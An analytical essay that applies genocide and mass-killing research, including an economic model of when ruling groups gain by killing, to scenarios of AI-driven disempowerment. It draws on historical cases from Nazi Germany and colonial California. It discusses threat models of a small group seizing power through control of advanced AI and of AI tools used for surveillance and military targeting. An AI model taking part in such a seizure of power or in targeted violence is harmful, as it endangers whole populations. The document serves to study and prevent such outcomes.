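# Mass disempowerment through AI: what research on preventing atrocities can and cannot tell us

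## Mass killing, early warning and the worry about AI

A mass killing is the deliberate killing of at least 1,000 noncombatants within about a year because of the group they belong to. Such killings are rare, with one or two countries experiencing a new episode in an average year, according to the Early Warning Project's *Statistical Risk Assessment 2022–23* (2022), a forecast from the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum. But the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) counted more than 76,000 deaths from one-sided violence (deliberate attacks on civilians) in 2025, the most since the Rwandan genocide of 1994.

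Political scientists, historians and lawyers have spent decades studying how mass killing starts and how to predict it. More recently, writers have asked what would happen to ordinary people if AI systems took over most of the work that economies, governments and armies now need people to do. They fear disempowerment, the lasting loss of a population's ability to influence the decisions that govern its life. Both fields study what keeps people safe from those who hold power over them, but very few authors have worked in both.

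### Definitions, and what they count

Genocide has a narrow legal definition. Under the 1948 United Nations convention, a person commits genocide by doing any of five things with intent to destroy all or part of a national, ethnic, racial or religious group: killing its members, causing them serious bodily or mental harm, imposing living conditions meant to destroy the group physically, preventing births within it, or forcibly transferring its children to another group. Prosecutors must therefore prove this intent, and the victims must belong to one of these four kinds of group.

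That list omits political groups for a diplomatic reason. The first draft included them, but the Soviet Union and its allies rejected it, as the political scientist Barbara Harff recounts in *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?* (2003). To fill the gap, scholars use the word politicide for cases in which the killers choose their victims mainly as opponents of the regime. Harff classifies the Iraqi government's Anfal campaign against the Kurds as politicide. Many Kurds served in Iraq's bureaucracy and army at the time, and the campaign's victims were mainly rural supporters of two Kurdish parties.

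Forecasters mostly prefer the term "mass killing" to "genocide" because it requires no proof of intent to destroy a group. The Early Warning Project counts an episode when an army, militia or rebel force within a country deliberately causes the deaths of 1,000 civilians whom it regards as members of a discrete group. Ethnicity, religion, politics, class, profession or home village can define that group. Deaths from starvation, forced relocation and forced labor count too, if the perpetrators used these methods to coerce people and could have expected widespread death. Most genocides meet this definition, as do many episodes that are not legally genocide.

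"Atrocity crimes" is the broadest of these terms. The United Nations uses it for genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes, and also includes ethnic cleansing, the forced removal of an ethnic group from a territory. Crimes against humanity are acts such as murder, enslavement and persecution committed as part of a widespread or systematic attack on any civilian population.

Cambodia shows how much this choice matters. Between 1975 and 1979 the Khmer Rouge killed between 1.5 million and two million people, about a quarter of the population, through executions, starvation and labor camps, according to The Irish Times' *Khmer Rouge Cambodia court rejects genocide appeal of last surviving leader* (2022). The dead included about 20,000 ethnic Vietnamese and 100,000 to 500,000 Cham Muslims, by the same account. The tribunal that later tried the leaders recognized genocide against only these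 two minorities, according to the legal scholar Rachel Killean (2022) in *Symposium on the ECCC*. The ECCC's *The Court Report 2018-2022*, the tribunal's own summary, lists the enslavement of the wider population as a crime against humanity. Even on the highest estimate for the minorities, the genocide verdicts do not cover roughly a million of the dead. Many Cambodians nonetheless use the word genocide for everything the regime did. Harff's list of cases classifies Cambodia as both politicide and genocide, with 1.9 to 3.5 million victims.

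Worldwide totals also depend on the definition used. *Introducing the Targeted Mass Killing Dataset* (Butcher, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2020) counts 201 episodes between 1946 and 2017 in which an organized armed force killed at least 25 civilians in a year while targeting a political, ethnic or religious group. Keeping only those with at least 1,000 deaths and evidence of intent, either public statements or organized preparation, leaves 72 genocides and politicides for 1955 to 2017. The standard dataset, built on Harff's definition, has 44 for the same period. Yet Harff's list also includes a case that Butcher and colleagues leave out, Angola's civil war, with 500,000 victims. They exclude it because retreating troops on both sides attacked their own supporters as readily as the enemy's, and most civilians died of hunger and disease. Any rate or forecast of genocide depends on decisions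 like these.

### How the field grew

Raphael Lemkin, a Polish-Jewish lawyer, coined the word genocide in 1944 and then campaigned for the treaty that the United Nations adopted in 1948. In the early 1980s, a few social scientists, including Harff, began to compare genocides systematically and look for common causes.

Statistical work followed the failure to act in Rwanda. In 1998 the CIA commissioned a study from Harff, after President Clinton had called for early warning of genocide. She examined 126 civil wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997, 35 of which led to genocide or politicide, to find which conditions one year earlier distinguished those 35. Using six factors together, she classified 74% of the cases correctly. The Early Warning Project began publishing forecasts for a general audience in September 2015, when The Monkey Cage's *A new project wants to forecast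 mass killings before they happen* (2015) reported its official launch. Each year it now ranks every country with more than 500,000 people by risk of mass killing. Myanmar, Chad and Sudan head the list for 2025–26. The field is still small. Butcher and colleagues cite a 2015 count of fewer than 50 quantitative studies of genocide and mass killing, compared with more than 500 of wars between states.

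At a United Nations summit in 2005, governments endorsed the "responsibility to protect", which gave the forecasts a practical purpose. Each state accepted a duty to protect its own population from atrocity crimes. States also agreed to help one another do this, and to act through the Security Council when a state manifestly failed. Governments have fallen well short of these commitments. In October 2026, the British barrister Helena Kennedy wrote in *Atrocities do not begin with killing* that her government's warning system was opaque and too closely tied to the analysis of armed conflict.

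That last complaint matters for AI because an AI transition need not involve a war. *The Atrocity Crimes Review* (2026) describes atrocity crimes as increasingly common in states without armed conflict. It comes from the Standing Group on Atrocity Crimes, a body of lawyers and parliamentarians that Kennedy chairs. Harff had found that almost all genocides of the previous half-century took place during or just after internal wars, revolutions or the collapse of a regime. Both statements can be true, because Kennedy's peacetime examples are incarceration, forced labor, surveillance and organized persecution, while Harff was counting campaigns to destroy a group. Perhaps peacetime states can do a great deal of harm but seldom reach mass killing.

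### From lost influence to killing

Neither field has a standard scale that runs from disempowerment to death. The one below is an inference from both, ordered roughly by severity.

| Outcome | What happens to the group |
|---|---|
| Loss of influence | Its votes, work and protests stop changing decisions, though its living standards may hold or even rise |
| Exclusion | It loses rights that others keep, such as citizenship or access to the courts |
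| Neglect | Those in power let its supply of food, medicine or housing fail when they could maintain it |
| Confinement | The authorities restrict its movement or hold its members in camps and prisons |
| Expulsion | Force or threats drive it from its land or its country |
| Killing | Armed actors deliberately kill its members in large numbers |

The stages in the table do not necessarily lead from one to the next. Almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, according to *Extreme power concentration*, a research profile from the career advice organization 80,000 Hours. Only one or two new mass killings begin each year, so most people with little political influence are in no immediate danger of massacre. Butcher and colleagues judge that most perpetrators of targeted killing aim to drive a group out, frighten it into irrelevance or use it as a scapegoat, rather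 than destroy it. Treating disempowerment as equivalent to killing would therefore greatly overstate the danger. It would also make disempowerment look harmless wherever no killing followed, even though it is a serious loss in its own right.

The earlier outcomes can still make the later ones easier to bring about. A group that has lost its vote, its lawyers and its newspapers has fewer means of stopping the next measure against it, and fewer outsiders hear about it. Kennedy describes such a sequence: officials compile lists, public language likens neighbors to vermin, and minorities lose their rights, all long before the killing starts. The current forecasting model in the Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for a New Intrastate Mass Killing* uses similar inputs, including the share of the population that faces discrimination, the repression of civil society, and how evenly social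 groups and economic classes share power. Their use in the model is limited evidence that they lead to mass killing, because a variable can improve a forecast without being a cause. Discrimination may simply be common in the kinds of country where wars and coups are also common.

Neglect is the hardest outcome to classify. Forecasters count deaths as mass killing if a government starves a region to break its resistance, but not if the deaths are an unanticipated result of some other policy. If a ruler wants nothing from people he no longer needs and stops paying for their food and medicine, the resulting deaths fall somewhere between these two cases.

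### Three threat models

In the first scenario that worries writers on AI, nobody plans the outcome. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes firms and ministries that replace people with AI systems because their competitors are doing so. States that come to depend on taxes from AI profits then have little reason to care what their citizens want. In the milder version, people stay comfortable but lose their influence. In the harsher one, they cannot afford necessities in a rich economy because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. On the scale above, this scenario is loss of influence followed by neglect. Even if many people died, it would not meet the definition of genocide or mass killing, because no one would have intended the deaths.

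In a seizure of power, a small group, perhaps the leaders of an AI company or a head of state, uses its control of advanced AI, possibly including military systems, to take over a government. The population may lose its influence within days, to identifiable people with their own aims. Whether those people would then commit atrocities is a separate question. 80,000 Hours notes that unchecked power has led to tyranny and atrocities in the past, though many coups have ended in ordinary dictatorship. The two scenarios can also occur together, since people whose labor has lost its value are less able to resist a takeover.

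Violence against a particular group with the help of AI does not require a transformed economy, and everyone outside the group may keep their jobs and their votes. The editors of Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, cite existing cases: social media feeds that spread hatred in Myanmar, the facial recognition and data analysis with which China monitors its Uyghur minority, and Gospel, an Israeli system for generating military targets that the editors consider likely linked to the very high civilian death toll in Gaza. This scenario is the closest to the historical cases, so lessons from atrocity research apply to it most directly.

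Most of the existing work on AI and atrocities concerns present tools. The Just Security symposium covers early warning, social media, drones that search for the graves of Mexico's disappeared, digital evidence in criminal trials, and targeted advertising to promote the laws of war. Writers on long-run disempowerment rarely draw on genocide research. Kulveit and colleagues mention genocide in passing, as an example of how badly human institutions have failed before, and 80,000 Hours gives atrocities half a sentence in its summary. Claims about how long-run disempowerment might end in mass killing are therefore mostly inferences from one field to the other.

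### Minorities and majorities

Those inferences face a large obstacle because the victims of past mass killings were usually minorities, or supporters of a defeated or rebellious party, and their killers could count on the help or indifference of many others. An AI transition, by contrast, could make most of the population economically useless at once.

Genocide law fits this case badly. An international judge at the Cambodian tribunal explained in 2014 that a protected group "cannot be the quasi entirety of the population", as Killean reports. One of the Cambodian judges, You Ottara, called the court's approach overly formalistic and argued that it could have asked whether the victims were essential to the survival of the Cambodian nation as it existed in 1975. The forecasters' definition is broader. It includes groups defined by class or profession, so a campaign against people without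 work or property could qualify.

In a few historical cases, the victims came from a majority. In 1972, Burundi's army, led by members of the Tutsi minority, massacred Hutu, who made up most of the country's population. The Pakistani army killed Bengalis in 1971, when they were more than half of Pakistan's people. Together with Cambodia, these cases show that numbers alone do not keep a population safe. But each of these regimes still needed people to grow its food and serve in its army. Kulveit and colleagues argue more generally that even the worst systems so far have depended on human participation, which left people some influence and brought systems down when they failed to meet basic needs.

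The danger to majorities therefore depends largely on why they have usually been safer. If rulers spared them because they needed their work, taxes and soldiers, AI could remove that protection. If rulers spared them because they had nothing to gain by killing them, or because too few people would have carried out the order, the effect of AI is less clear, and researchers cannot use the historical record to settle it for a state that runs without human labor. An AI transition might also never affect the majority as a single group. Some occupations and regions would lose their economic value years before others, and migrants might lose their legal protection before citizens did. Each group would then be a minority facing people who still had power, which is the situation atrocity researchers know best.

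## A formal model of when a ruling group gains by killing

Whether rulers gain by killing people they do not need is partly an economic question. *Strategic Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, 2015) models a country with two groups, one of them in power. In the model, the ruling group gains by killing members of the other group when keeping that group at peace costs more than it produces. The three economists had civil wars and oil states in mind, and their model does not include AI.

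Esteban, Morelli and Rohner do not deny that hatred plays a part in mass killing. In the first version of their paper (2010), they wrote that they wanted to see whether a decision to exterminate could result from rational calculation, regardless of how its planners presented it.

### The order of moves

Call the groups i and j, with j in power. They have N_i and N_j members, N in all. Each person produces output worth β per period. The country also earns rents, R: income that flows to whoever controls an asset, such as an oil field, and needs little labor from the population. The surplus to divide in each period is therefore

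S = βN + R

A war costs d. The last quantity, δ, lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much the groups care about the future. If δ is 0.95, they value 100 next year as much as 95 today.

In a simple version of the game, each period begins with production. Group j offers group i part of the surplus, and group i accepts or rebels. If it rebels, the winner of the war takes power and whatever is left after the war. The group then in power decides whether to pay the other group, exploit it or kill its members. Production has already happened by this point, so rulers who kill lose their victims' work only from the next period on.

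A ruling group with unlimited power, meaning that no law or foreign army restrains it, may gain more by killing people than by exploiting them, even though the dead produce nothing. People whose output the rulers take this year can rebel next year, and rulers who want to prevent that have to keep paying them. Killing permanently ends both the threat and the payments. Expulsion has the same effect in the model, and Esteban and colleagues (2010) did not distinguish between the two.

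### When peace holds

Under unlimited power, Esteban and colleagues find that the groups stay at peace if

R < (d − βN)(1 − δ) + δβN_j

The formula can be read as a comparison between the least that group i will accept and the most that group j will give up. It follows from the assumptions that each group's chance of winning a war equals its share of the population and that everyone expects the winner to destroy the loser.

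In an example country of 100 people, 60 belong to the ruling group and 40 to group i. A war costs 20, δ is 0.95, each person produces 1 a year, and rents are 50 a year, so the annual surplus is 150. Group i would win a war 40% of the time. Victory would bring it 130 in the year of the war and 90 in every later year, which is its own output of 40 plus the rents of 50. At this δ, an income that starts next year is worth 19 times its annual amount, so victory is worth 130 + 19 × 90 = 1,840, and a 40% chance of it is worth 736. A payment of 36.8 every year is also worth 736, so group i will accept no less than that.

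Group j also has a limit: it will pay up to 38 a year rather than kill group i. Killing group i would save the annual payment starting now, but lose 40 a year in output starting next year. Because of the one-year delay, that loss is equivalent to losing 38 a year starting now. Group i wants 36.8, so peace holds by a narrow margin.

Over the whole future, paying is worth 2,264 to the ruling group and killing is worth 2,240. Exploiting group i for a year and then facing a revolt is worth only about 1,415. If group i could never revolt, permanent exploitation would be worth 3,000. In this example, killing is nearly the best choice only because the victims could revolt.

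In symbols, group i demands (N_i/N)[(1 − δ)(S − d) + δ(βN_i + R)] a year, and group j will pay at most δβN_i. Peace requires the demand to be smaller than this limit, and multiplying both sides of that inequality by N/N_i gives the peace condition.

The table shows what happens when labor loses its value and everything else stays the same.

| Output per person (β) | Peace holds if rents are below | Least group i accepts when R = 50 | Most group j will pay |
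|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 | 36.8 | 38 |
| 0.5 | 27 | 28.2 | 19 |
| 0.1 | 6.2 | 21.3 | 3.8 |
| 0 | 1 | 19.6 | 0 |

As β falls to zero, group i's value to the rulers disappears, but its demand drops by less than half, because most of what it could win in a war is rents. A country with rents of 50 goes from peace to a war of extermination somewhere between the first two rows, although the groups' feelings about each other have not changed. If group i wins the war, it does the killing instead of the original rulers.

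The size of the ruling group also matters. If it has 10 members instead of 60 and β is 1, peace holds only when rents are below 5.5, because rebels would have a 90% chance of winning and would lose little by killing ten people. This result depends on the assumption that the relative size of the two sides determines their chances of winning a war.

### A guaranteed share can backfire

Constitutions, peace agreements and foreign donors sometimes oblige rulers to leave part of the country's income to a group without power. Call this guaranteed share λ, measured against the average income: if λ is one half, every member of group i must receive at least half of what an equal division would give. Peace then requires

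λ < δβN/(βN + R)

Each person in group i has a claim worth λS/N a year and produces β. If the rulers kill that person, they save the value of the claim at once and lose the output from the next year on, so they gain whenever λS/N is greater than δβ. With rents of 50, the highest guarantee compatible with peace is 63% of average income when β is 1, 48% when β is 0.5 and 16% when β is 0.1. When labor is worth nothing, any guarantee gives the rulers a reason to kill.

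In the worked example, the groups were at peace with an annual payment of 36.8. If a treaty raises the guarantee to two thirds of average income, group j must pay 40 a year and its total falls to 2,200. Killing is still worth 2,240, so it becomes the better choice for group j, and the treaty endangers the people it was supposed to help.

In 2010, Esteban and colleagues described a paradox in which forcing a bad regime to treat a minority better can fuel massacres, because rulers who are no longer allowed to discriminate against the minority have more to gain from killing its members. They used Darfur as an illustration. The killing there began in 2003, when Sudan's oil income was growing and peace agreements elsewhere in the country had raised the prospect of elections.

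The paradox arises only under an unusual kind of outside pressure, strong enough to make rulers pay but too weak to stop them from killing. Donors can create such pressure when they tie aid to a power-sharing agreement but are unwilling to send troops if it collapses. The argument fails where the same courts and police enforce the payments and protect the people entitled to them. This matters for proposals such as a basic income paid out of AI profits, which would also entitle people to payments.

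### When killing is limited

Foreign governments may also threaten to intervene if a massacre grows too large, which in effect caps the number of people a ruler can kill. With this cap, no mass killing occurs in the model when rents are below the cost of war (R < d).

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose neither side can wipe out the other, the groups fight in every period, and each wins in proportion to its numbers. Group j can then expect an income of

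(N_j/N)(βN + R − d) = βN_j + (N_j/N)(R − d)

The first term is group j's own output. The second is its share of R − d, the rents the groups are fighting over minus the cost of the war. Killing members of group i increases that share, which helps group j only if R − d is positive. If it is negative, a larger share means that group j bears more of the loss.

A cap on killing can therefore protect people in a poor country. With β at 0.1 and rents of 10, a regime with unlimited power fails the peace condition, which requires rents below 6.2. A regime under a cap commits no mass killing, because rents are below the war cost of 20. In a productive country the cap may do harm. With β at 1 and rents of 40, there is peace under unlimited power, because rebels who expect to be exterminated if they lose settle for less. Under a cap they would survive defeat, so they have less reason to settle, and in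 the calculation above group j gains by killing some of them. Morelli (2016), in *Incentives and constraints for mass killings*, warns that nobody can judge caps on killing, or minimum standards for defeated minorities, without looking at the country's economy and social divisions.

### Group size and foreign wars

In the 2010 version, the groups also choose how hard to fight. Larger groups gain more from massacre, so in a country with one large and one small group, only the large one would kill after a victory. The small group knows this and fights harder to avoid losing. When the groups are similar in size, either both would kill after a victory or neither would. If both would, both fight harder.

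Wars between states offer a rough check on the idea that ruling groups kill to reduce claims on their budget. A defeated foreign population has no claim on the victor's budget, so the victor gains little by killing its members. Esteban and colleagues counted mass killing in 50 of the 152 civil wars between 1960 and 2000, and in none of the 23 wars between states. But the difference could have other causes. For instance, guerrillas hide among civilians much more often in civil wars, and armies attack the civilians to get at them. The period also leaves out the Second World War, in which Germany murdered millions of civilians in countries it had conquered.

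### What the data show

Esteban and colleagues tested the model on country data from 1960 to 2007. They identified mass killings using Harff's list of genocides and politicides, which is stricter about intent than the Early Warning Project's definition. Mass killing was under way in 3.5% of country-years (a country-year is one country observed for one year). They estimated the annual risk at 3.3% for a country without oil and 5.9% for a country whose oil income equals 75% of its GDP.

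So a great deal of oil is associated with nearly double the risk, but even then about 94 years in 100 pass without mass killing. Very few countries come close to 75%. *Natural resources and conflict* (Morelli and Rohner, 2023) mentions Norway and Saudi Arabia as rich in oil and free of such turmoil, which shows that other factors matter a great deal.

Democracy was mostly statistically insignificant once the authors controlled for other differences between countries. This result is not good evidence on the guaranteed share, λ, because the level of democracy is a poor measure of it. A country can hold free elections in which a minority always loses. In 2010 the authors pointed out that their argument concerns the process of democratization, when rulers see new obligations coming, and that statistical studies had hardly looked at that process.

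A second test, which compared ethnic groups, found that small groups living on oil-rich land were more likely to become victims. This fits the idea that killers have material motives, but it fits equally well with governments simply attacking such groups to take their land, whether or not the groups have any claim on the national budget. The victims' small size is also hard to reconcile with the guaranteed-share argument, since paying a small group its share costs little.

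Other researchers have found mixed results. In *Development and the Risk of Mass Atrocities*, a survey of the statistical literature, Hoeffler (2016) noted that Montalvo and Reynal-Querol found no significant link between income from natural resources and genocide in data for 1960 to 1999. But Querido, who studied violence by African governments, found more of it in countries with oil and alluvial diamonds. Hoeffler also objects that *Strategic Mass Killings* analyzes violence by governments and rebels together. Other studies find that rebels commit much of the violence against civilians, and oil income seems unlikely to explain what rebels do, since oil companies work with governments and stay out of rebel territory. The objection is weaker for the largest massacres, because governments carry out almost all of them, as Esteban and colleagues noted in 2010.

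Her survey contains more direct evidence on whether armed groups treat civilians worse when they can do without them. Rebels funded by foreign states kill more civilians, apparently because they no longer depend on local people for food, shelter and information. But Wood found no such effect for rebels who funded themselves with gemstones or drugs. Armed groups that don't depend on the population seem to be more dangerous to it in some circumstances, but nobody has established which.

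All of these results are correlations, and Hoeffler avoids the word "cause" for that reason. Violence can also produce the pattern, because a war shrinks the rest of the economy and so raises oil's share of GDP even if oil income has not changed. Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by studying events that the violence did not cause, such as changes in world prices. Morelli and Rohner report that in Colombia, rising oil prices increased conflict, while rising coffee prices reduced it. Coffee takes much more labor to produce than oil, so a higher coffee price raises wages and makes fighting less attractive. This is good evidence that the amount of labor an industry needs affects violence, but it concerns armed conflict in one country, and most armed conflict is not mass killing.

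The sample of countries with mass killings is small, and the measures are crude. Oil income is a proxy for all rents, and no dataset records what a particular group's work is worth to the people in power.

### If AI output counts as rents

Applying this model to AI is an inference that Esteban and colleagues did not make. AI systems that do most of a country's work would, like an oil field, produce income for whoever controls them while needing few workers. Automation would then both raise R and lower β.

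Suppose the total surplus stays at 120 while income moves from workers to AI. At first β is 1 and rents are 20, far below the limit of 53. Peace fails once β drops below about 0.78, when AI earns roughly 42 of the 120. These numbers are not a forecast, since capital already earns more than a third of national income in many peaceful countries. The calculation shows only that a country can reach the point where peace fails without becoming any poorer.

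Morelli and Rohner argue that underground resources such as oil make war more likely than farms and factories do, because the winner usually gets them intact. AI differs in a reassuring way, since data centers, power plants and chip factories are easier to wreck. If a rebellion would permanently destroy the AI systems, rebels would have no rents to capture and would settle for less. With the numbers above, peace would then hold at any level of rents, as long as people's work was still worth something.

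Suppose next that AI goes further and leaves group i with no power at all. The annual gain to group j from killing group i is

x − δβN_i

where x is whatever group j has to pay it. People who can neither rebel nor claim a share receive nothing, so x is zero. As long as their work has any value, killing them is a loss to the rulers. When their work has no value, the gain is exactly zero. The model gives no material reason to kill people who are completely powerless.

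The dangerous period comes earlier, while people keep their claims but have lost their productive value. They may still vote, draw pensions, use hospitals and be able to revolt, and a ruler who thinks only of income sees all of this as expense with nothing in return. In the last row of the table, group i demands 19.6 a year, and group j will not pay any of it and would gain the whole amount by killing. Economic redundancy, when those in power no longer need a group's work, taxes or military service, could lead to killing in this way, but redundancy alone is not enough.

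Military AI would change this period in two ways. The model assumes that larger groups win wars, which is why a ruling group of ten is so insecure. An army of machines would let a small group defeat a large one, making it possible to kill a majority. It would also remove the fear of revolt that gives rulers a reason to kill. If group j were certain to win every war, group i's demand would fall to zero, leaving only claims that somebody else enforced.

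The model assumes that the guaranteed share is fixed and that only death or expulsion can end a claim. Real rulers in that position can also cancel pensions, suspend elections and strip people of citizenship, usually more easily and with less risk than carrying out a massacre. Killing for gain would therefore require rulers who are strong enough to massacre a population but unable to ignore its rights, perhaps because courts, allies or their own supporters still insist on payment. That combination has occurred, but it covers fewer cases than the phrase "useless people" suggests. Most redundant populations seem more likely to lose their rights than to be killed.

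### Costs and motives outside the model

A material gain of exactly zero offers only fragile safety, because small factors that the model ignores could make the gain positive or negative. One is the cost of keeping people alive. They need food, and they use land and energy that an owner of AI systems might want for something else. If this costs c per person each year, rulers gain c a year from each death, even when nobody can rebel or claim anything. They could get this gain without killing, by no longer providing food and medicine. Subsistence costs therefore give rulers more reason for neglect, which Kulveit and colleagues feared, than for massacre.

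The model also leaves out ideology and conscience, which matter more when rulers have less to gain or lose materially. While people's work is valuable, a ruler who hates them would lose that work by killing them, and this may restrain him. Once their work is worth nothing, even mild hatred could be enough to lead him to kill, though a mild scruple could also outweigh the material gain from killing. Anderton and Brauer (2019), in *Mass Atrocities and their Prevention*, survey economic research on the subject and find that scholars now widely accept strategic explanations of mass killing but want to combine them with psychology, sociology and politics.

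The model probably also understates the economic loss from killing in an economy that runs on human labor, because it assumes that the survivors go on producing as before. Anderton and Brauer cite an estimate that Rwanda's GDP fell by 58% in 1994, the year of the genocide, and took 17 years to return to the level it would otherwise have reached. The killers murdered roughly a tenth of the population, so most of that fall came from war, flight and the collapse of ordinary business. Rulers who considered this would expect a loss much larger than their victims' wages. An automated economy might be less exposed to such disruption, which would weaken a deterrent that the model leaves out.

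Finally, the model has only two groups. Esteban and colleagues defended this in 2010 by arguing that countries with two large groups are the most dangerous, and they left cases with more than two groups for later work. This is a serious gap for an AI transition, because the model assumes that the ruling group is a single body whose members all share in the rents, while automation would make most of them redundant too. Soldiers, officials and middle-class supporters who helped to destroy one group because it had become a burden would have reason to wonder whether they were next. They might refuse to help if they saw this in time. Otherwise, each round of killing would leave a smaller group in power, with the same calculation to make about the people who remained.

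## What history shows about economic usefulness and survival

A simple version of the worry about AI is that rulers protect the people they need and kill or abandon the rest. No whole population has ever lost its economic value at once, so nobody can test the idea directly. But many regimes have sorted people by their ability to work, and some have killed workers they badly needed. The best comparisons are cases where a regime's need for labor changed while its view of a group stayed the same, or where it needed the labor of two groups and treated them differently. Both kinds of case occurred in Nazi Germany, and the records are unusually full.

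### Disabled patients in Germany

Aktion T4 was the Nazi program for killing adult patients in hospitals and care homes. Browning (2004) describes how it worked in *The Origins of the Final Solution*. In September 1939 the Interior Ministry ordered institutions to fill out a form on several kinds of patient, including anyone who had been there for more than five years and anyone who could not work and had one of a long list of conditions. A pool of about 40 doctors decided from the forms who should die. Staff at six killing centers murdered those people with carbon monoxide.

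A patient's ability to work strongly affected their chance of survival. Hospitals had to describe each patient's labor productivity in detail, according to German History in Documents and Images, an online archive that reproduces one of the forms. *Exclusion of adults*, on the T4-Denkmal victims' memorial website, explains that patients who worked productively and independently were the most likely to survive. Bedridden or restless patients were much more likely to die. Whether an illness was hereditary made no practical difference. This is good evidence that economic value mattered, because the eugenics movement, which gave the program its scientific excuse, was concerned above all with heredity.

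In *Die Opfer der nationalsozialistischen “Euthanasie-Aktion T4”*, Hohendorf, Rotzoll and Richter (2002) studied the files of victims of the Nazi "euthanasia" program T4. Hospital staff had described a third of these victims as not working and almost half as working "mechanically". Another 5% had worked productively, which would mean about 3,500 people if the same share held for the whole program.

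Nazi officials called the victims "useless eaters", according to History on the Net, a popular history site, and T4's staff calculated how much food the killings had saved. *Hartheim Euthanasia Centre*, an encyclopedia article on one of the killing centers, describes an internal brochure that put the savings at 141,775,573.80 Reichsmarks, assuming that the 70,273 people killed would otherwise have lived another ten years. That is about 55 pfennigs per person per day, or some 14 million marks a year in total, less than 0.02% of Germany's national income at the time. A former employee testified that he had compiled the brochure at the end of 1942, more than a year after the gassing of these patients had stopped. The calculation was therefore a justification after the fact, and the saving was far too small to have made the killings economically necessary.

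The killings had other motives from the start. Hitler had said in 1935 that he would introduce "euthanasia" if war came, and Browning reports that Hitler spoke of severely ill patients with open disgust. Some incentives were local and material. In Pomerania, the Nazi governor won the support of Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, by promising him emptied hospitals for use as barracks. But Browning finds that no single need for space drove the killings in the region. American eugenicists of the period also regarded many poor and disabled people as a burden and persuaded many states to pass sterilization laws, but no state set up a killing program.

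Jewish patients lost even the limited protection that work gave. T4's doctors at first judged them by the same criteria as other patients, but from June 1940 the organization collected them in whole groups and killed them regardless of their condition or prospects.

### The church protests of 1941

T4's staff falsified death certificates, but the program soon became an open secret. On August 3, 1941, Clemens August von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, condemned the killings in a sermon. He warned that a state that could kill unproductive people could also kill the old, people disabled at work and badly wounded soldiers. On August 24, Hitler ordered a halt to T4.

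The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Nazi "Euthanasia" Program* attributes the order to halt T4 to widespread public knowledge of the killings and to protests, especially from clergy. Some historians give the protests less weight, because T4's planners had expected in 1939 to kill about 70,000 people and had just reached that number. Both explanations can be true, since a regime gives up a program more easily when it has already done most of what it planned.

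The halt ended the gassing of patients brought from ordinary German institutions, but the killing of disabled people continued. Doctors went on murdering children with overdoses of medication, and had killed about 5,000 of them by the end of the war. Within months the regime ordered the killing of adults to resume in greater secrecy, and staff in ordinary hospitals killed them with drugs and starvation. By most estimates, more patients died after the halt than before it.

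Staff at the killing centers also murdered people from other groups. According to the DÖW, an Austrian archive on resistance and Nazi persecution, staff at Hartheim, in Austria, killed between 8,000 and 10,000 concentration camp prisoners after T4 officially ended, along with several hundred forced laborers from eastern Europe who could no longer work. In October 1941 Viktor Brack, one of T4's organizers, offered its expertise for gassing Jews in the occupied east. An official in the ministry for those territories replied that he saw no objection if the victims were unfit for work. The SS never carried out that plan, but men from T4 later ran the death camps of Belzec, Sobibor and Treblinka.

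The patients had no more economic value after Galen's sermon than before it, but they had relatives, parishes and a bishop who belonged to a German public whose loyalty Hitler wanted in wartime. Camp prisoners and foreign laborers had nobody in a position to complain. This suggests that people without economic value can still be protected by those whom the rulers need, though in this case the protection was partial and came after 70,000 deaths.

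### Soviet prisoners of war

The strongest evidence that usefulness can save lives comes from Germany's treatment of captured Soviet soldiers. Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, and by April 1942 more than two million of these prisoners had died.

Hunger was German policy. Planners intended to use Soviet food to feed the troops and cover Germany's own food deficit. In October 1941 the army sharply cut rations for prisoners it considered unfit for labor, according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site that draws on the historian Christian Streit's work. On November 13 Eduard Wagner, the army's quartermaster general, said those prisoners "have to die of starvation".

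German leaders had counted on a quick victory. When the Soviet army held out, they had to draft men from the war industries to replace their casualties, and decided to fill some of the empty jobs with Soviet prisoners, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Nazi Ideology and Soviet Prisoners of War*. Rations rose slightly. The death rate fell but stayed well above that of other prisoners of war, and it rose again in 1943 and 1944 as men in mines and on building sites died of hunger and disease, according to the museum's *Forced Labor Soviet POWs January 1942 through May 1945*. The museum's *Nazi Persecution of Soviet Prisoners of War* puts the number dead by the end of the war at 3.3 million, about 57% of those captured.

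Nazi racial doctrine had not changed, so the shift in policy is hard to explain without the labor shortage. But at least three fifths of the deaths came in the first ten months. The rulers had based their treatment of the prisoners on how much labor they expected to need, and by the time they realized they needed more, two million potential workers were dead. Even then, they improved conditions only as far as they thought the work required.

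### Settlers who wanted land

Colonizers' economic plans affected what they did to the people already living there. Some colonizers lived off native labor and taxes. Others came to stay and farm the land themselves, and for them the existing population was in the way. *World Turned Outside*, an essay on settler colonial studies, explains that the field rests on this distinction between land and labor. The historian Patrick Wolfe, one of the field's founders, warned against equating the pursuit of land with mass murder. His *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native* (2006) calls settler colonialism "inherently eliminatory but not invariably genocidal". Settlers could also remove a people by driving it away or by absorbing its children into their own society.

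California is a useful case because one kind of colonizer replaced the other there. *Mass murders of California Indians in 'American Genocide'* (2016), a review of a book by the historian Benjamin Madley, describes how Spanish colonizers and their Mexican successors wanted to keep Indians as mission inmates or cheap farm labor. The Americans who arrived in their thousands after 1846 instead treated them as a menace to be destroyed. Between 1846 and 1873 the Indian population fell from 150,000 to 30,000, according to USC Dornsife's *Benjamin Madley presents on the genocide of California Indians*. Newsweek reports Madley's estimate that vigilantes, militiamen and soldiers killed between 9,000 and 16,000 people, and probably many more.

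On those figures, direct killing accounts for roughly 8% to 13% of the decline. Disease, hunger, exposure and displacement caused much of the rest, often because settlers had taken the land people lived on. Demand for labor had not protected the population earlier, either. Between 1769 and 1846, under rulers who wanted workers, it fell from perhaps 310,000 to 150,000, largely through disease and dispossession.

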